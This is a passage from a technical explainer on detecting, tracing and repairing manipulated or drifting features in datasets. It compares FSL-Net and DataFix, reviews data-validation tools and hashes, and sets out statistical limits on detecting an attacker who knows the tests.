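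DataFix was weakest on E10, which FSL-Net handled well. FSL-Net also did clearly better on the three categorical datasets, Phenotypes, Founders and Canine. The two results overlap because E10 applies only to categorical data.

FSL-Net and DataFix differ more in speed than in accuracy. FSL-Net was 36 times faster on average and 136 times faster on Phenotypes, where it took 2 minutes and DataFix took up to 13 hours. On Canine, FSL-Net took 12 minutes and DataFix took 9 hours. DataFix's running time varies widely because some manipulations need many more rounds of removal and retraining than others, while FSL-Net processes each pair of samples once. Only SelectKBest was faster than FSL-Net, and it was much less accurate. These times exclude FSL-Net's training, but users can download the trained network.

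An owner with a large table could therefore run FSL-Net first, then use DataFix if small errors or plausible forgeries are a concern.

### Results on images

Barrabés and colleagues tested both methods on two more image collections. They used 10,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR10, and COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from different angles. The scores are averages over manipulations and fractions of features altered.

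| Dataset and method | F-1 score | Average time | Longest time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10, FSL-Net | 0.957 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR10, DataFix | 0.891 | 18 minutes | 49 minutes |
| COIL-100, FSL-Net | 0.972 | 29 minutes | 50 minutes |
| COIL-100, DataFix | 0.981 | 2 hours 55 minutes | 9 hours 9 minutes |

DataFix was slightly more accurate than FSL-Net on COIL-100, even though, according to the 2023 paper, it is designed for tables and won't work optimally on images. FSL-Net was still faster, but only by a factor of nine on CIFAR10 and six on COIL-100.

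Barrabés and colleagues altered 5% of the pixel positions in MNIST, about 39 pixels, and marked FSL-Net's correct flags, misses and false flags on sample images. FSL-Net was effective at finding random replacement (E1) but less consistent with rounding (E5) and joint shuffling (E8).

Most pixels in MNIST images are black or close to white, so rounding changes only the grey ones at the edges of the strokes, and the result still looks like part of a digit. The dataset's 784 features are all the positions in a 28 × 28 image, including corners that are blank in every image. Shuffling or rounding a column of zeros doesn't change it, so there is nothing to detect, but the benchmark would still count it as a missed manipulation.

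### How far to trust the scores

The same research group built the benchmark and both of the leading methods. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the group took some care to be fair. In 2023 Barrabés and colleagues tuned DataFix and its competitors on 15 simulated datasets, then tested them on the twelve listed above. But one group chose the manipulations and datasets, and other choices could change the ranking. In the simulations, two of the conditional tests beat DataFix on two datasets where only the correlations had changed.

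The 2025 comparison gives all four conditional tests the true number of altered features, which neither FSL-Net nor DataFix receives. The 2023 study ran all four tests with and without this number, and the two that had beaten DataFix in the simulations did poorly without it. This makes the lead of FSL-Net and DataFix more convincing, since a dataset's owner rarely knows how many features were altered.

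The treatment of unfinished runs has the opposite effect. Several methods ran out of time on the largest datasets. In 2023, for instance, MRMR and Fast-CMIM produced no results for Founders and Canine, and two of the conditional tests produced none for those two datasets or for Dilbert and Phenotypes. For the averages in the 2025 paper, Barrabés and colleagues replaced each missing score with the lowest score any competing method achieved in the same experiment.

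If a method scores 0.9 on eight datasets and doesn't finish on the other four, where it is given the lowest score of 0.1, its average is 0.63. This penalty is reasonable for choosing a method to run on a large table, but it makes the average a poor guide to accuracy on a small one.

Barrabés and colleagues also report medians across datasets, which don't require replacement scores. The conditional tests do better by median, though FSL-Net still leads them overall. On E4, DataFix and the nearest-neighbour conditional test beat FSL-Net. The medians also have a drawback, because if a method finished only the smaller datasets, its median covers only those.

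As noted earlier, FSL-Net trained on close relatives of several test manipulations, so its scores on those are weaker evidence. These are the pairs:

| In training | In the benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T3 | E3 | T3 draws values from the reference, E3 shuffles the query's own values |
| T5 | E7 | the type of neural network that transforms the values |
| T6 | E8 | as for T3 and E3, but with all altered features together |
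| T7 and T8 | E9 and E10 | possibly the number of neighbours |

The training versions of the nearest-neighbour manipulations skipped 5 and 6 neighbours, which suggests that the benchmark used one of these numbers. FSL-Net outperformed DataFix most clearly on E10, after training on nearly the same manipulation. However, DataFix still did better on E9, even though FSL-Net had trained on a version of that manipulation too.

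Every query in the benchmark contains altered features, usually at least 5% of the total, so the scores do not show how often a method raises a false alarm on clean data. They are also of little use for judging performance when manipulation is rare. If a method flags 95% of altered features and 1% of untouched ones, about 83% of its flags are correct when 5% of features are altered, but only about 9% are correct when 0.1% are altered.

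| Features altered | Precision | F-1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The method is equally good in all three rows, but if one sensor in 1,000 is bad, about ten out of eleven flags would be false.

Choosing the altered features at random also makes shuffling easier to find than it might be in practice. Even when a quarter of the features are altered, the feature most closely related to an altered one is untouched about three times in four. Real faults often affect neighbouring instruments together, for example when sensors share a circuit board. If somebody shuffled a whole group of related sensors together, the strong relations within the group would stay intact, and the shuffling would leave evidence only in the weaker relations with sensors outside it.

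It is also hard to tell whether small differences between methods are due to chance. Repeating the whole benchmark would have taken too much computation, so in 2023 Barrabés and colleagues repeated only the Energy experiments, using five random seeds with 25% of the features altered. The scores varied little, but Energy has only 26 features and nearly 20,000 rows, so this doesn't show how stable the results are for Canine, which has 198,473 features and 1,444 rows.

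No independent group appears to have replicated these comparisons. The code for both methods is public, and anyone can rerun the tests on datasets such as MNIST and Musk2. A full replication would be harder because the dog DNA is private and researchers have to apply for access to the UK Biobank, which supplied the Phenotypes data. These two datasets are among the three on which FSL-Net had its clearest advantage.

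## Confirming, tracing and repairing a flagged feature

A flag means only that a column differs from the trusted sample by more than the chosen threshold. The owner should first save an untouched copy of the query, then check that the difference is real and look for its cause. The owner can then restore the column, repair it or do without it.

### Checking the flag

The easiest check is to repeat the comparison on query rows that were not used to flag the feature. These should come from the same source and period as the original rows, because an intermittent fault may be absent from later ones. If no more rows will arrive, the owner can set aside half of the query rows before the first comparison.

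The second comparison needs a lower threshold because it covers fewer features. Suppose a lenient search flags 20 of 1,000 features. Testing only those 20 on fresh rows with a Bonferroni correction requires a threshold of 3.02 standard errors, while testing all 1,000 would require 4.06. A feature that has truly shifted by 4.8 standard errors passes the lower threshold 96% of the time and the higher one 77% of the time. Fresh rows also give a fairer estimate of the size of the shift, since features often get flagged partly because chance enlarged their differences. But natural drift will usually show up again in the fresh rows, so a repeated flag doesn't show that the feature was tampered with.

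The next step is to look at the raw values, before any scaling or averaging. Some patterns suggest a cause.

| Pattern in the raw values | Possible cause |
| --- | --- |
| A new constant gap from a related column | a calibration slip or a deliberate offset |
| Values about 1.61 times the expected ones | a switch from miles to kilometres |
| Many values of 0, −1 or 999 | a new code for missing data |
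| Long runs identical to earlier readings | a replayed recording |
| Far fewer distinct values than before | rounding or a failed sensor |

The timing of a change can also help identify its cause. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats slow changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. This rule is weak, because drift can be abrupt and attacks can be slow. The guidance itself lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and a patient attacker can shift a sensor's readings by a tenth of a degree a day. The date of the change is more useful for finding out what else happened then, such as a software update or a technician's visit.

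### What hashes, signatures and records prove

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different code, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same code. If the owner recorded a file's hash on Tuesday and gets a different one on Friday, the file changed in between.

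A matching hash does not show that the file was correct on Tuesday. If the south thermometer was already reading five degrees low when the owner saved the file, the hash will still match. An attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can also make them match, so the hash belongs where people with access to the data cannot edit it.

A *digital signature* ties a file to a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Provenance* is who supplied the data and what happened to it afterwards.

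| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching hash | the file is the same as when somebody recorded the hash | whether the data were correct then |
| Valid signature | someone with a particular key signed exactly this file | whether the signer was right, and whether a thief had the key |
| Provenance record | who supplied the data, and which changes people logged | whether the supplier's data were true, and whether anyone skipped the log |
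| Statistical flag | the column differs from the trusted sample by more than the threshold | why it differs |

Two attacks in the NSA guidance show that a hash can reveal changes made after it was computed, but not changes made before. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, people who download the collection can detect and discard the replacements. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before the copy is made. A hash of the published copy will still match, because it was computed from the edited page.

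Comparing the data with a trusted sample can catch values that were already false when they arrived, if they change the distribution enough, so the owner learns more by using both checks.

| | Hash matches | Hash differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature flagged | The data may have been false on arrival, or they may have drifted. | Something changed the file later. Compare it with a backup. |
| Feature not flagged | Neither check found a problem. | The change may be harmless reformatting, or one that the comparison misses. |

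An owner who records a separate hash for each column of a dataset can later identify every column that has changed, however small the change. A single hash for the whole file would show only that something had changed. Sorting the rows or saving the numbers with fewer decimals also changes the hashes, so the owner has to standardize the row order and number format before computing them.

The agencies recommend hashes for data in storage and in transit. They want the supplier to sign the original dataset, and whoever revises it to sign the revision, using signature standards that should withstand quantum computers. They also recommend a signed provenance database in which people can add entries but not alter old ones. Before training a model, developers should check the training database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the database.

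To address drift, they recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs, comparing the distributions of training and test data, and updating models regularly. They recommend continuous monitoring in healthcare and other high-stakes uses. They leave the choice of statistics and thresholds to the operator.

### Comparing each batch with a stored profile

Data-validation tools automatically compute and store a profile of a trusted batch, then compare later batches with it. The stored profiles can also help show when a feature changed, even if nobody kept the raw data.

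TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source tool from Google, begins with a *schema*, a list of the expected features with their types and permitted values. To compare a categorical feature between two batches of data, it can then use the largest difference in any one category's share. In an example from TensorFlow's guide, the user sets a threshold of 0.01 for a column of payment types. The share of cash payments differs by 0.0436 between the batches, so the tool reports the column and identifies cash as the category that differs most.

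A threshold of 0.01 suits only large batches. If half of all payments are in cash and each batch has 1,000 rows, two batches will differ by more than 0.01 by chance almost two times in three. Google's data warehouse BigQuery runs the same comparison with a default threshold of 0.3, according to Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*. At that setting, a category could grow from 5% to 34% of the rows without an alert. For numerical features, the default threshold is a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.3. A shift of 0.16 standard deviations in a normally distributed feature produces a divergence below 0.005, so it would raise no alert, although a test of means would flag it half the time for 100 features with 1,000 rows per sample.

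Amazon's equivalent is SageMaker Model Monitor, which uses an engine based on Deequ, an open-source library for checking data. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* defines the distance for numerical features as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a default threshold of 0.1. With 100 rows in each sample, about 70% of untouched columns reach that threshold by chance. With a million rows, almost none do, but shifts smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation still fall below it. Model Monitor also has a version of the distance for small samples, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

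AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* announced that the service would close to new customers on 30 July 2026. The replacements it suggests use Evidently AI, another open-source tool, whose default settings depend on the size of the reference dataset.

| Tool | Numerical features | Categorical features | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | largest difference in any category's share | chosen by the user |
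| BigQuery | Jensen–Shannon divergence | largest difference in any category's share | 0.3 |
| SageMaker Model Monitor | largest gap between cumulative distributions | largest difference, or a chi-square test | 0.1 |
| Evidently AI, small reference | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | chi-square test | p-value of 0.05 |
| Evidently AI, over 1,000 rows | a distance | a distance | 0.1 |

These settings detect broad changes better than a single bad column. By default, the batch version of AWS's replacement sends an alert when more than 30% of the features drift, so one forged column in 100 would not trigger it. A simpler version has a default of 5% and can also send an alert when any feature on a critical list drifts. Someone looking for manipulation should read the results for each column and replace the fixed limits with thresholds suited to the number of rows and features.

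The choice of baseline also affects which changes are detected. TensorFlow Data Validation checks for drift by comparing consecutive batches, such as Monday's with Tuesday's. If somebody raises a category's share by 0.8 percentage points a day, a threshold of 0.01 may never produce an alert, even though the share rises by 24 points in a month. Also comparing each batch with a fixed reference would reveal the cumulative change.

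Other tools learn the normal range from past batches. A Deequ example in slides from the Berlin Buzzwords technology conference (2019) raises an alarm when the row count is more than three standard deviations from its usual value. The service described in AWS's *Anomaly detection in Amazon Glue Data Quality* predicts a range from trends and seasonal patterns, and needs only three data points to start. It treats a reported anomaly as normal in later runs unless somebody excludes it, so ignoring the first alert lets the manipulated data into the baseline.

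### Ranking flags by their effect on a model

Tracing a flag takes people's time, so an owner with 40 flags has to choose which to trace first. If the data feed a model, the owner can start with the features that have changed its predictions most. In a model that predicts with a weighted sum, a feature's effect on the average prediction is its weight times the change in its mean.

Most models are not that simple. *SHAPSHIFT* (2026), by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, describes a method for decision trees that divides the change in a model's average prediction among the questions in the tree.

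Suppose a bank's decision tree first splits applicants by whether they have a job. It approves 10% of those without one. It splits the others by income, and approves 40% of those earning under $50,000 and 80% of the rest. In the reference, 70% of applicants have jobs, and half of those earn under $50,000. In the query, 80% have jobs, and 20% of those earn under $50,000. We can compute the approval rate for every combination of reference and query figures.

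| Share with jobs | Share of those with low incomes | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (reference) | 50% (reference) | 45.0% |
| 80% (query) | 50% (reference) | 50.0% |
| 70% (reference) | 20% (query) | 53.4% |
| 80% (query) | 20% (query) | 59.6% |

Changing the employment figure adds 5.0 points if it comes first and 6.2 if it comes second, for an average of 5.6. Changing the income figure adds 8.4 points if it comes first and 9.6 if it comes second, for an average of 9.0. These averages are *Shapley values*, and they add up to the whole rise of 14.6 points. If both columns have flags, the owner should look at income first.

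No single tree in a random forest accounts for all of its predictions, so Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree separately and keep the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. They tried this on a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant. The predicted malignancy rate was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best tree left 0.4% of the change unexplained and the worst left 31.2%. One feature of the cell nuclei accounted for most of the change. For a neural network, they first fit a tree that imitates it.

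This ranking measures effect and doesn't establish which features were manipulated. If somebody relabelled unemployed applicants as employed, the share of low earners among those recorded as employed would probably rise, and part of the change would be attributed to the income question even though nobody had altered the income column.

The average prediction can also stay the same while the individual predictions become useless, for example when a model predicts with a weighted sum and somebody shuffles its most important column. If the true answers are available for some query rows, the owner should compare the model's errors on the two samples as well. A feature that the model ignores may still be the best evidence that someone broke in.

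### Tracing the feature to its source

A flagged column has often passed through several steps, such as unit conversion, averaging and merging with other tables. If the owner saved the output of each step, comparing those outputs with trusted ones will show where the difference first appears. With 16 steps, this takes four comparisons if the owner starts in the middle and halves the remaining steps each time. If the raw readings differ, the cause is the instrument, the supplier or a real change in what was measured.

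Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing a map of what affects what, both inside a machine-learning system and in its surroundings. An investigator uses the map to find out:

1. which part of the system the shift came from, and so which team should handle it
2. which component within that part could have caused it, such as a failed job or an outdated table
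3. whether a change in the outside world could explain it, if no internal cause turns up.

At each stage, the investigator checks whether a variable's relation to its direct causes has changed. Suppose a company's younger customers log in 10 times a month on average and its older ones 4 times. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 7. If the share of younger customers rises to 80%, the average in the activity column rises to 8.8 because the mix of customers has changed, although neither group behaves differently. If the average rises to 8.8 while the mix stays the same, something else has changed, perhaps the customers' habits or the program that counts logins.

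The map also includes settings and operating conditions, such as the version of a model or the age of a table. If the parsing error rate jumped on the same day as the activity column, the investigator has a specific fault to look for. Sometimes the investigator can trace the change to customer activity itself but to none of its known causes. Leest and colleagues accept that the investigator then cannot tell an internal fault from an unknown outside influence. Their paper outlines the approach with invented scenarios and leaves its evaluation to later research. The map may also omit the route an intruder used, because it includes only what its author knew about.

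### Restoring or undoing the change

If there is a backup from before the change with a valid signature, restoring the column from it is usually best. If the data were false on arrival, no good copy exists, but the owner may be able to reverse the error. For example, once an inspection shows that the south thermometer reads five degrees low, adding five to every reading recovers the true temperatures. Similarly, dividing by 1.609 converts kilometres back to miles.

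Shuffling, random replacement and rounding destroy information, so the owner can't recover the original values even after finding the cause. The owner has to estimate them or drop the column.

### Filling in new values with DF-Correct

DF-Correct, the repair half of DataFix, estimates new values for the flagged columns and leaves the others unchanged. Barrabés and colleagues designed it to make the query as hard as possible to distinguish from the reference.

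1. Delete all values in the flagged columns of the query.
2. Fill the gaps in three ways: with predictions from the most similar rows, with predictions from linear regression, and with random draws from the reference.
3. Train classifiers to tell each of the three versions from the reference, and keep the version with the smallest total variation distance. If the distance is below 0.1, stop.
4. Otherwise, train new classifiers on the reference and the repaired query, adding reference rows with shuffled values as further examples of bad data.
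5. Pick out the query rows that look least like reference rows, up to half of the total. If the two samples had the same distribution, a classifier would place about half of the query rows on each side, so there is no reason to change more than that.
6. Collect candidate values for the flagged columns from the reference, the three filled versions, the current repair and shuffled reference rows.
7. Try every candidate in each selected row, and keep the one that the classifier considers most likely to belong to the reference.
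8. Measure the distance again, and repeat from step 4 if it is still too large. One or two rounds are usual, because the search is slow on large datasets.

The limited list of candidates prevents the program from choosing arbitrary numbers that fool one particular classifier without resembling real data. Retraining the classifier after each round serves the same purpose.

Barrabés and colleagues compared DF-Correct with 13 other methods, from filling in the column's mean to neural networks. They used three statistical distances to measure how far each repaired query was from the reference, and subtracted the distance between the two samples before any manipulation. DF-Correct came closest overall. Linear regression and prediction from similar rows, two of the simplest methods, came next. On MNIST, five methods beat DF-Correct on one of the distances. In one simulation with 200 altered columns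 out of 1,000, most of the methods shown increased the difference between the samples.

These tests score a method on how closely its repaired data resemble the reference, which is what DF-Correct is designed to achieve. For a more practical test of whether the repaired data are useful, Barrabés and colleagues trained models on repaired versions of the Musk2 and Energy datasets and tested them on the reference, once with only the repaired columns and once with all the columns. The table gives balanced accuracy for Musk2, where higher is better, and the typical prediction error for Energy, where lower is better.

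| Training data | Musk2, repaired columns only | Musk2, all columns | Energy, repaired columns only | Energy, all columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, unaltered query | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.093 | 0.082 |
| DF-Correct | 0.902 | 0.957 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Linear regression | 0.871 | 0.938 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Column mean | 0.500 | 0.961 | 0.122 | 0.083 |

DF-Correct was much better than filling in the column mean when the model had only repaired columns to learn from, but the two were nearly equal when all columns were available. Filling a column with its mean is almost the same as dropping it, because the column then contains no information. Repair by linear regression more than doubled the error on Energy, so a poor repair can be much worse than none. Dropping the flagged features is a reasonable default if the model has plenty of untouched ones.

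### A repaired column can still be false

On Energy, models trained on DF-Correct's repaired values did slightly better than those trained on the true values. DF-Correct may have had an advantage because it can copy values from the reference, which also served as the test data.

The greenhouse example shows how a convincing repair can mislead. On Monday, the south thermometer always read one degree above the north one. Applying that rule to Tuesday's north readings gives 20, 22, 25, 25, 22 and 19 degrees for the south end, which happen to be correct. But suppose a vent at the south end had stuck open on Tuesday, making the air there three degrees colder. The rule would still give the same six numbers, which would match the reference and hide the open vent. Adding five degrees to the faulty readings instead would have revealed it.

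Checking whether the repaired values are correct requires outside evidence, such as readings from a second thermometer or a paper record. Comparing the repaired column with the reference again cannot show this, because DF-Correct set the values to pass that comparison.

The owner should therefore keep the original column and store the repaired one separately, with a note of the method and a signature from whoever made the change. The NSA guidance recommends something similar for cropped or resized images. The owner should also keep repaired rows out of future reference samples, because they would make the old relations between features look more stable than they are.

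## When the attacker knows what is being compared

DF-Correct chooses values that let a repaired column pass the comparison with the reference. An attacker who knows what the owner compares can choose false values in the same way. The owner then needs to know which changes a comparison will reveal no matter how carefully the attacker chooses them.

### Different data with the same summaries

Suppose the owner compares only means and variances, and an attacker alters four of a thermometer's five readings.

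| | Readings (°C) | Mean | Variance | Average cubed deviation from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| Altered | 19, 20, 21, 23, 27 | 22 | 10 | 18 |

The mean and variance are the same, so the owner sees no difference. Comparing the average cubed deviation as well would expose this forgery, but other sets of five readings match the original on all three summaries. This is possible because three summaries put only three constraints on five values that the attacker can change. In a column of 1,000 readings, any short list of summaries misses many possible changes.

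An attacker who knows which summary is being compared must still keep it close to the reference's to avoid detection. With 100 features and 1,000 rows in each sample, a column passes the test of means only if its mean is within about 0.16 standard deviations of the reference's. That may be enough for an owner who needs only the column's average, but it does little for one who acts on each reading, for example to switch on a heater.

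### The limit for a single column

Comparing more summaries narrows the attacker's choices, but only up to a point. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies one column of n independent readings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The owner knows this distribution exactly. The attacker must move every reading up or down by the same amount a, and the owner knows a but not the direction of each change.

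If the attacker picks the signs without seeing the readings, the average squared reading rises by a², as with the random noise in the benchmark. The standard error of that average is about √(2/n), so the rise is a²√(n/2) standard errors. If a shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4), this number grows with n, and the owner will almost certainly detect the noise in a large enough sample.

An attacker who sees the readings first can move high ones down more often than up, and low ones up more often than down. Smirnov found probabilities for these moves that give the altered readings the same normal distribution as the originals, so no test of that column can tell them apart. The construction occasionally has to leave a reading unchanged, which the rules forbid. But if a is below (π/√2)/√(ln n), the chance of this happening anywhere in the column tends to zero as n grows.

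When a is above π/√(ln n), a test exists. The owner divides the number line into bands of width a, with the first centred on zero, and labels them alternately even and odd. The attack moves every reading it alters from an even band to an odd one, or the reverse. With 10,000 readings and a at 1.04, the even bands hold about 5,064 genuine readings on average, and the attack reduces this to about 4,936. The count varies by about 50, so a test that reports an attack when the odd bands hold the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

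| When the attacker chooses the signs | Meaning of the figure | Formula | Value at n = 10,000 (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing the data | scale of detectable noise | n^(−1/4) | 0.10 |
| After seeing the data | scale of undetectable changes | 1/√(ln n) | 0.33 |
| After seeing the data | every test fails below this | (π/√2)/√(ln n) | 0.73 |
| After seeing the data | a test works above this | π/√(ln n) | 1.04 |

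The theorem doesn't cover values between 0.73 and 1.04. Collecting more data also helps much less against an attacker who sees the readings. Halving the first scale takes 160,000 rows, 16 times as many, while halving the second takes 10^16 rows.

These limits become exact only as n goes to infinity, but Smirnov's proof also gives a bound for a particular n. The false alarm rate and the miss rate of any test must add up to at least (1 − G)^n, where G is approximately (4/π) × e^(−π²/(2a²)). Random guessing gives a total of 1. With 10,000 readings, the total is at least 0.99 when a is 0.6, 0.58 when a is 0.7, and 0.28 when a is 0.73. Attacks of 0.6 standard deviations are therefore practically undetectable at this sample size, but the bound is too weak to show this for attacks close to 0.73.

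*Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection* (Huang, 2026) guarantees that, with 10,000 readings, a smoother version of the band test keeps both error rates at or below 10% when a is at least 1.13. For noise with signs chosen blindly, a test of the average squared reading reaches the same error rates when a is about 0.19. For a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, these values of a correspond to 3.2 and 0.5 degrees.

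The band test works only because the attacker has to move every reading by a known amount. Smirnov also considers an attacker who may leave some readings alone. However much data the owner has, this attacker can move the other readings by one standard deviation without being detected if slightly more than 0.9% of all readings are left unchanged, or by two standard deviations if slightly more than 37% are.

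*Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) lets the attacker change each reading by a different amount and limits only the overall size of the change. A normal distribution is symmetric, so reflecting every reading about the mean leaves the distribution unchanged. The typical change (the root mean square) in that case is two standard deviations, and the paper shows that the owner can detect anything much larger.

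The owner's ability to detect changes also depends on the shape of the distribution. Huang considered readings from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp central peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. With 10,000 readings, the owner can detect fixed-size changes of 0.33 standard deviations with error rates of at most 10%, even if the attacker sees the data. A real column may therefore be easier to protect than a normally distributed one, though reflection would still work on any symmetric distribution.

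An attacker who stays within these limits can't raise the column's average or make extreme readings more common, since either would change the distribution. The attacker can still corrupt individual rows, for example by replacing a low reading with a high one, but other features in the same rows can reveal the change.

### Features outside the attacker's control

Smirnov's theorem covers a single feature. The calculations here extend the idea to a pair of features, assuming that both are normally distributed and that the attacker controls only one.

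Suppose the attacker changes every reading in a column by a = 0.6 standard deviations, keeps the column's distribution intact and cannot see the partner column. To keep the variance the same, the changes must partly cancel the readings' own variation, which multiplies the correlation with the partner by 1 − a²/2, or 0.82. A correlation of 0.8 then falls to 0.66. With 10,000 rows in each sample, that is a drop of 22 standard errors, which the owner would notice immediately, although checking the column alone would reveal practically nothing.

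A weakly correlated partner is much less useful. A correlation of 0.2 falls to 0.16, a drop of only 2.6 standard errors, which is below the threshold of 3.48 for 100 tests.

An attacker who can read the partner's values, but not change them, can do better by also preserving the feature's relation to its partner. To keep the joint distribution intact, the attacker can alter only the part of each reading that the partner doesn't predict. This limits the typical change to at most 2√(1 − ρ²) standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the two features.

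| Correlation with the partner | Largest typical change that leaves the joint distribution intact (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.995 | 0.20 |

For a thermometer with a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, the limit falls from 5.6 degrees without a partner to 0.6 degrees with a nearly identical partner. A group of partners lowers the limit in the same way if ρ measures how well they jointly predict its reading.

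The first row of the table also applies when every other feature is independent of the altered one, so having 1,000 such features is no better than having none. The protection also disappears when an attacker controls a whole group of correlated features that is unrelated to everything else, for example by replaying a recording of all of them.

### Attacks on two-sample tests

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, tested how easily an attacker can hide a difference between two samples. They used six tests, including versions of maximum mean discrepancy and tests based on classifiers. The samples came from different distributions, and the combined tests always detected this before the attack. The attacker knew every detail of the tests but could make only small changes to one sample, at most 0.03 or 0.05 per value depending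 on the dataset. Within that limit, the attacker used a computer to search for changes that would make the samples seem alike to all six tests at once.

To defend one test, Xu and colleagues trained its similarity measure, or kernel, on attacked samples. In each training step, they altered a sample to hide the difference and then adjusted the kernel to reveal it again. The table shows the share of differences that the tests detected.

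| Data | Six tests combined, under attack | Retrained test, no attack | Retrained test, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blob (simulated clusters) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| HDGM (simulated, more features) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Retraining restored nearly all of the lost power on the two image datasets but failed on the other three. On two of those three, it also made the test worse at detecting differences when there was no attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training samples were too small and the training attacks too strong. Adding the retrained test to the other six gave 0.54 on Higgs and at least 0.73 on the other datasets.

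These experiments measured only detection. The benchmark for DataFix and FSL-Net has no comparable result, because its ten manipulations do not adapt to the method being tested. High scores on it therefore don't show that either method could identify the altered features if an attacker had designed the changes to evade it.

Tests have done better against attackers with a different goal. An *adversarial example* is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. An early study found that maximum mean discrepancy couldn't tell batches of such images from clean ones. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) traced this failure to how the test had been used. The earlier kernel compared raw pixels in a simple way and wasn't tuned to the data. The usual permutation threshold also assumes that the images are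 independent, but an attacker may make several from one original. Gao and colleagues instead compared the features that a trained classifier extracts from the images, tuned the kernel, and set the threshold with a bootstrap that allows for dependence.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that a test of this kind still needs large batches. In one experiment it detected 91% of attacks with 100 images but only 59% with 20. Instead of maximum mean discrepancy, they measured how widely the classifier's features spread and how the features vary together when a little random noise is added to the images. With batches of 10 and pixel changes of at most 4/255 of the full range, their method detected nearly every attack. It also held up against an attack designed with knowledge of the method. Non-malicious changes in the data can also trigger it.

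These attacks may be easier to detect because fooling a classifier requires particular changes to the image, which tend to leave traces in the classifier's own features. Similarly, Mendelson and colleagues show mathematically that if half of the attacker's total change must fall on one known reading, the owner can detect a change of a fixed size by checking that reading, however many others there are.

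### When the attacker can alter only some rows

Some tests have guarantees that hold as long as the attacker has altered only a limited number of rows. *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) starts from an ordinary permutation test and raises its threshold by 2rΔ, where r is the number of rows that may be corrupt and Δ is the most that one row can change the test's measure of difference. The false alarm rate then stays at its intended level, whatever the corrupt rows contain.

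For maximum mean discrepancy with a similarity of at most 1 and 1,000 rows in each sample, Δ is √2/1000. Allowing for 10 corrupt rows raises the threshold by 0.03, and allowing for 100 raises it by 0.28. The distance can't exceed 1.41, so the test can't raise an alarm once the allowance reaches 500 rows. The test loses little power as long as r is not much larger than the square root of the sample size.

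Such a test is useful when the reference may contain a few bad rows, or when an attacker wants to cause false alarms. It doesn't help with a column that is false in every row and, by design, it misses small forgeries that an owner may be looking for.

How much an attacker gains by seeing the data depends on the problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how to decide between two known distributions when an attacker controls a share of the rows. In that problem, seeing the data first helps the attacker no more than controlling a slightly larger share would. But a test designed for a share just below the true one can fail completely, with error rates that add up to nearly 1 in large samples.

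In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found that seeing the data gives the attacker a larger advantage when the owner tests for a shift in the mean across many features. If the attacker controls a share ε of the rows and the number of features is very large, the owner needs roughly 1/ε times as many rows when the attacker can see the data. For a share of 1%, that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The researchers suggest that keeping data secret could therefore be a partial defence. However, the test that benefits from secrecy takes too long to run on large datasets, and they give evidence that any fast test needs about as many rows whether or not the data is secret.

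### Which defences help

**Each added summary** limits the attacker further and raises the Bonferroni threshold only slightly. Summaries that cover several features help most, because Smirnov's limit applies to every possible test of a single column. Xu and colleagues' combined tests also withstood attack better than most of the individual tests, but still missed more than half of the differences on three of the five datasets.

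**Secret or random summaries.** Keeping the summaries secret can stop an attacker who has tailored a forgery to a known list, such as the mean and variance in the five-reading example. It doesn't help against an attacker who preserves the whole distribution. In Smirnov's setting, knowing the owner's test gives the attacker almost no advantage. Xu and colleagues also found that attacks designed against some tests can weaken others, so an attacker may not need to know which test the owner uses.

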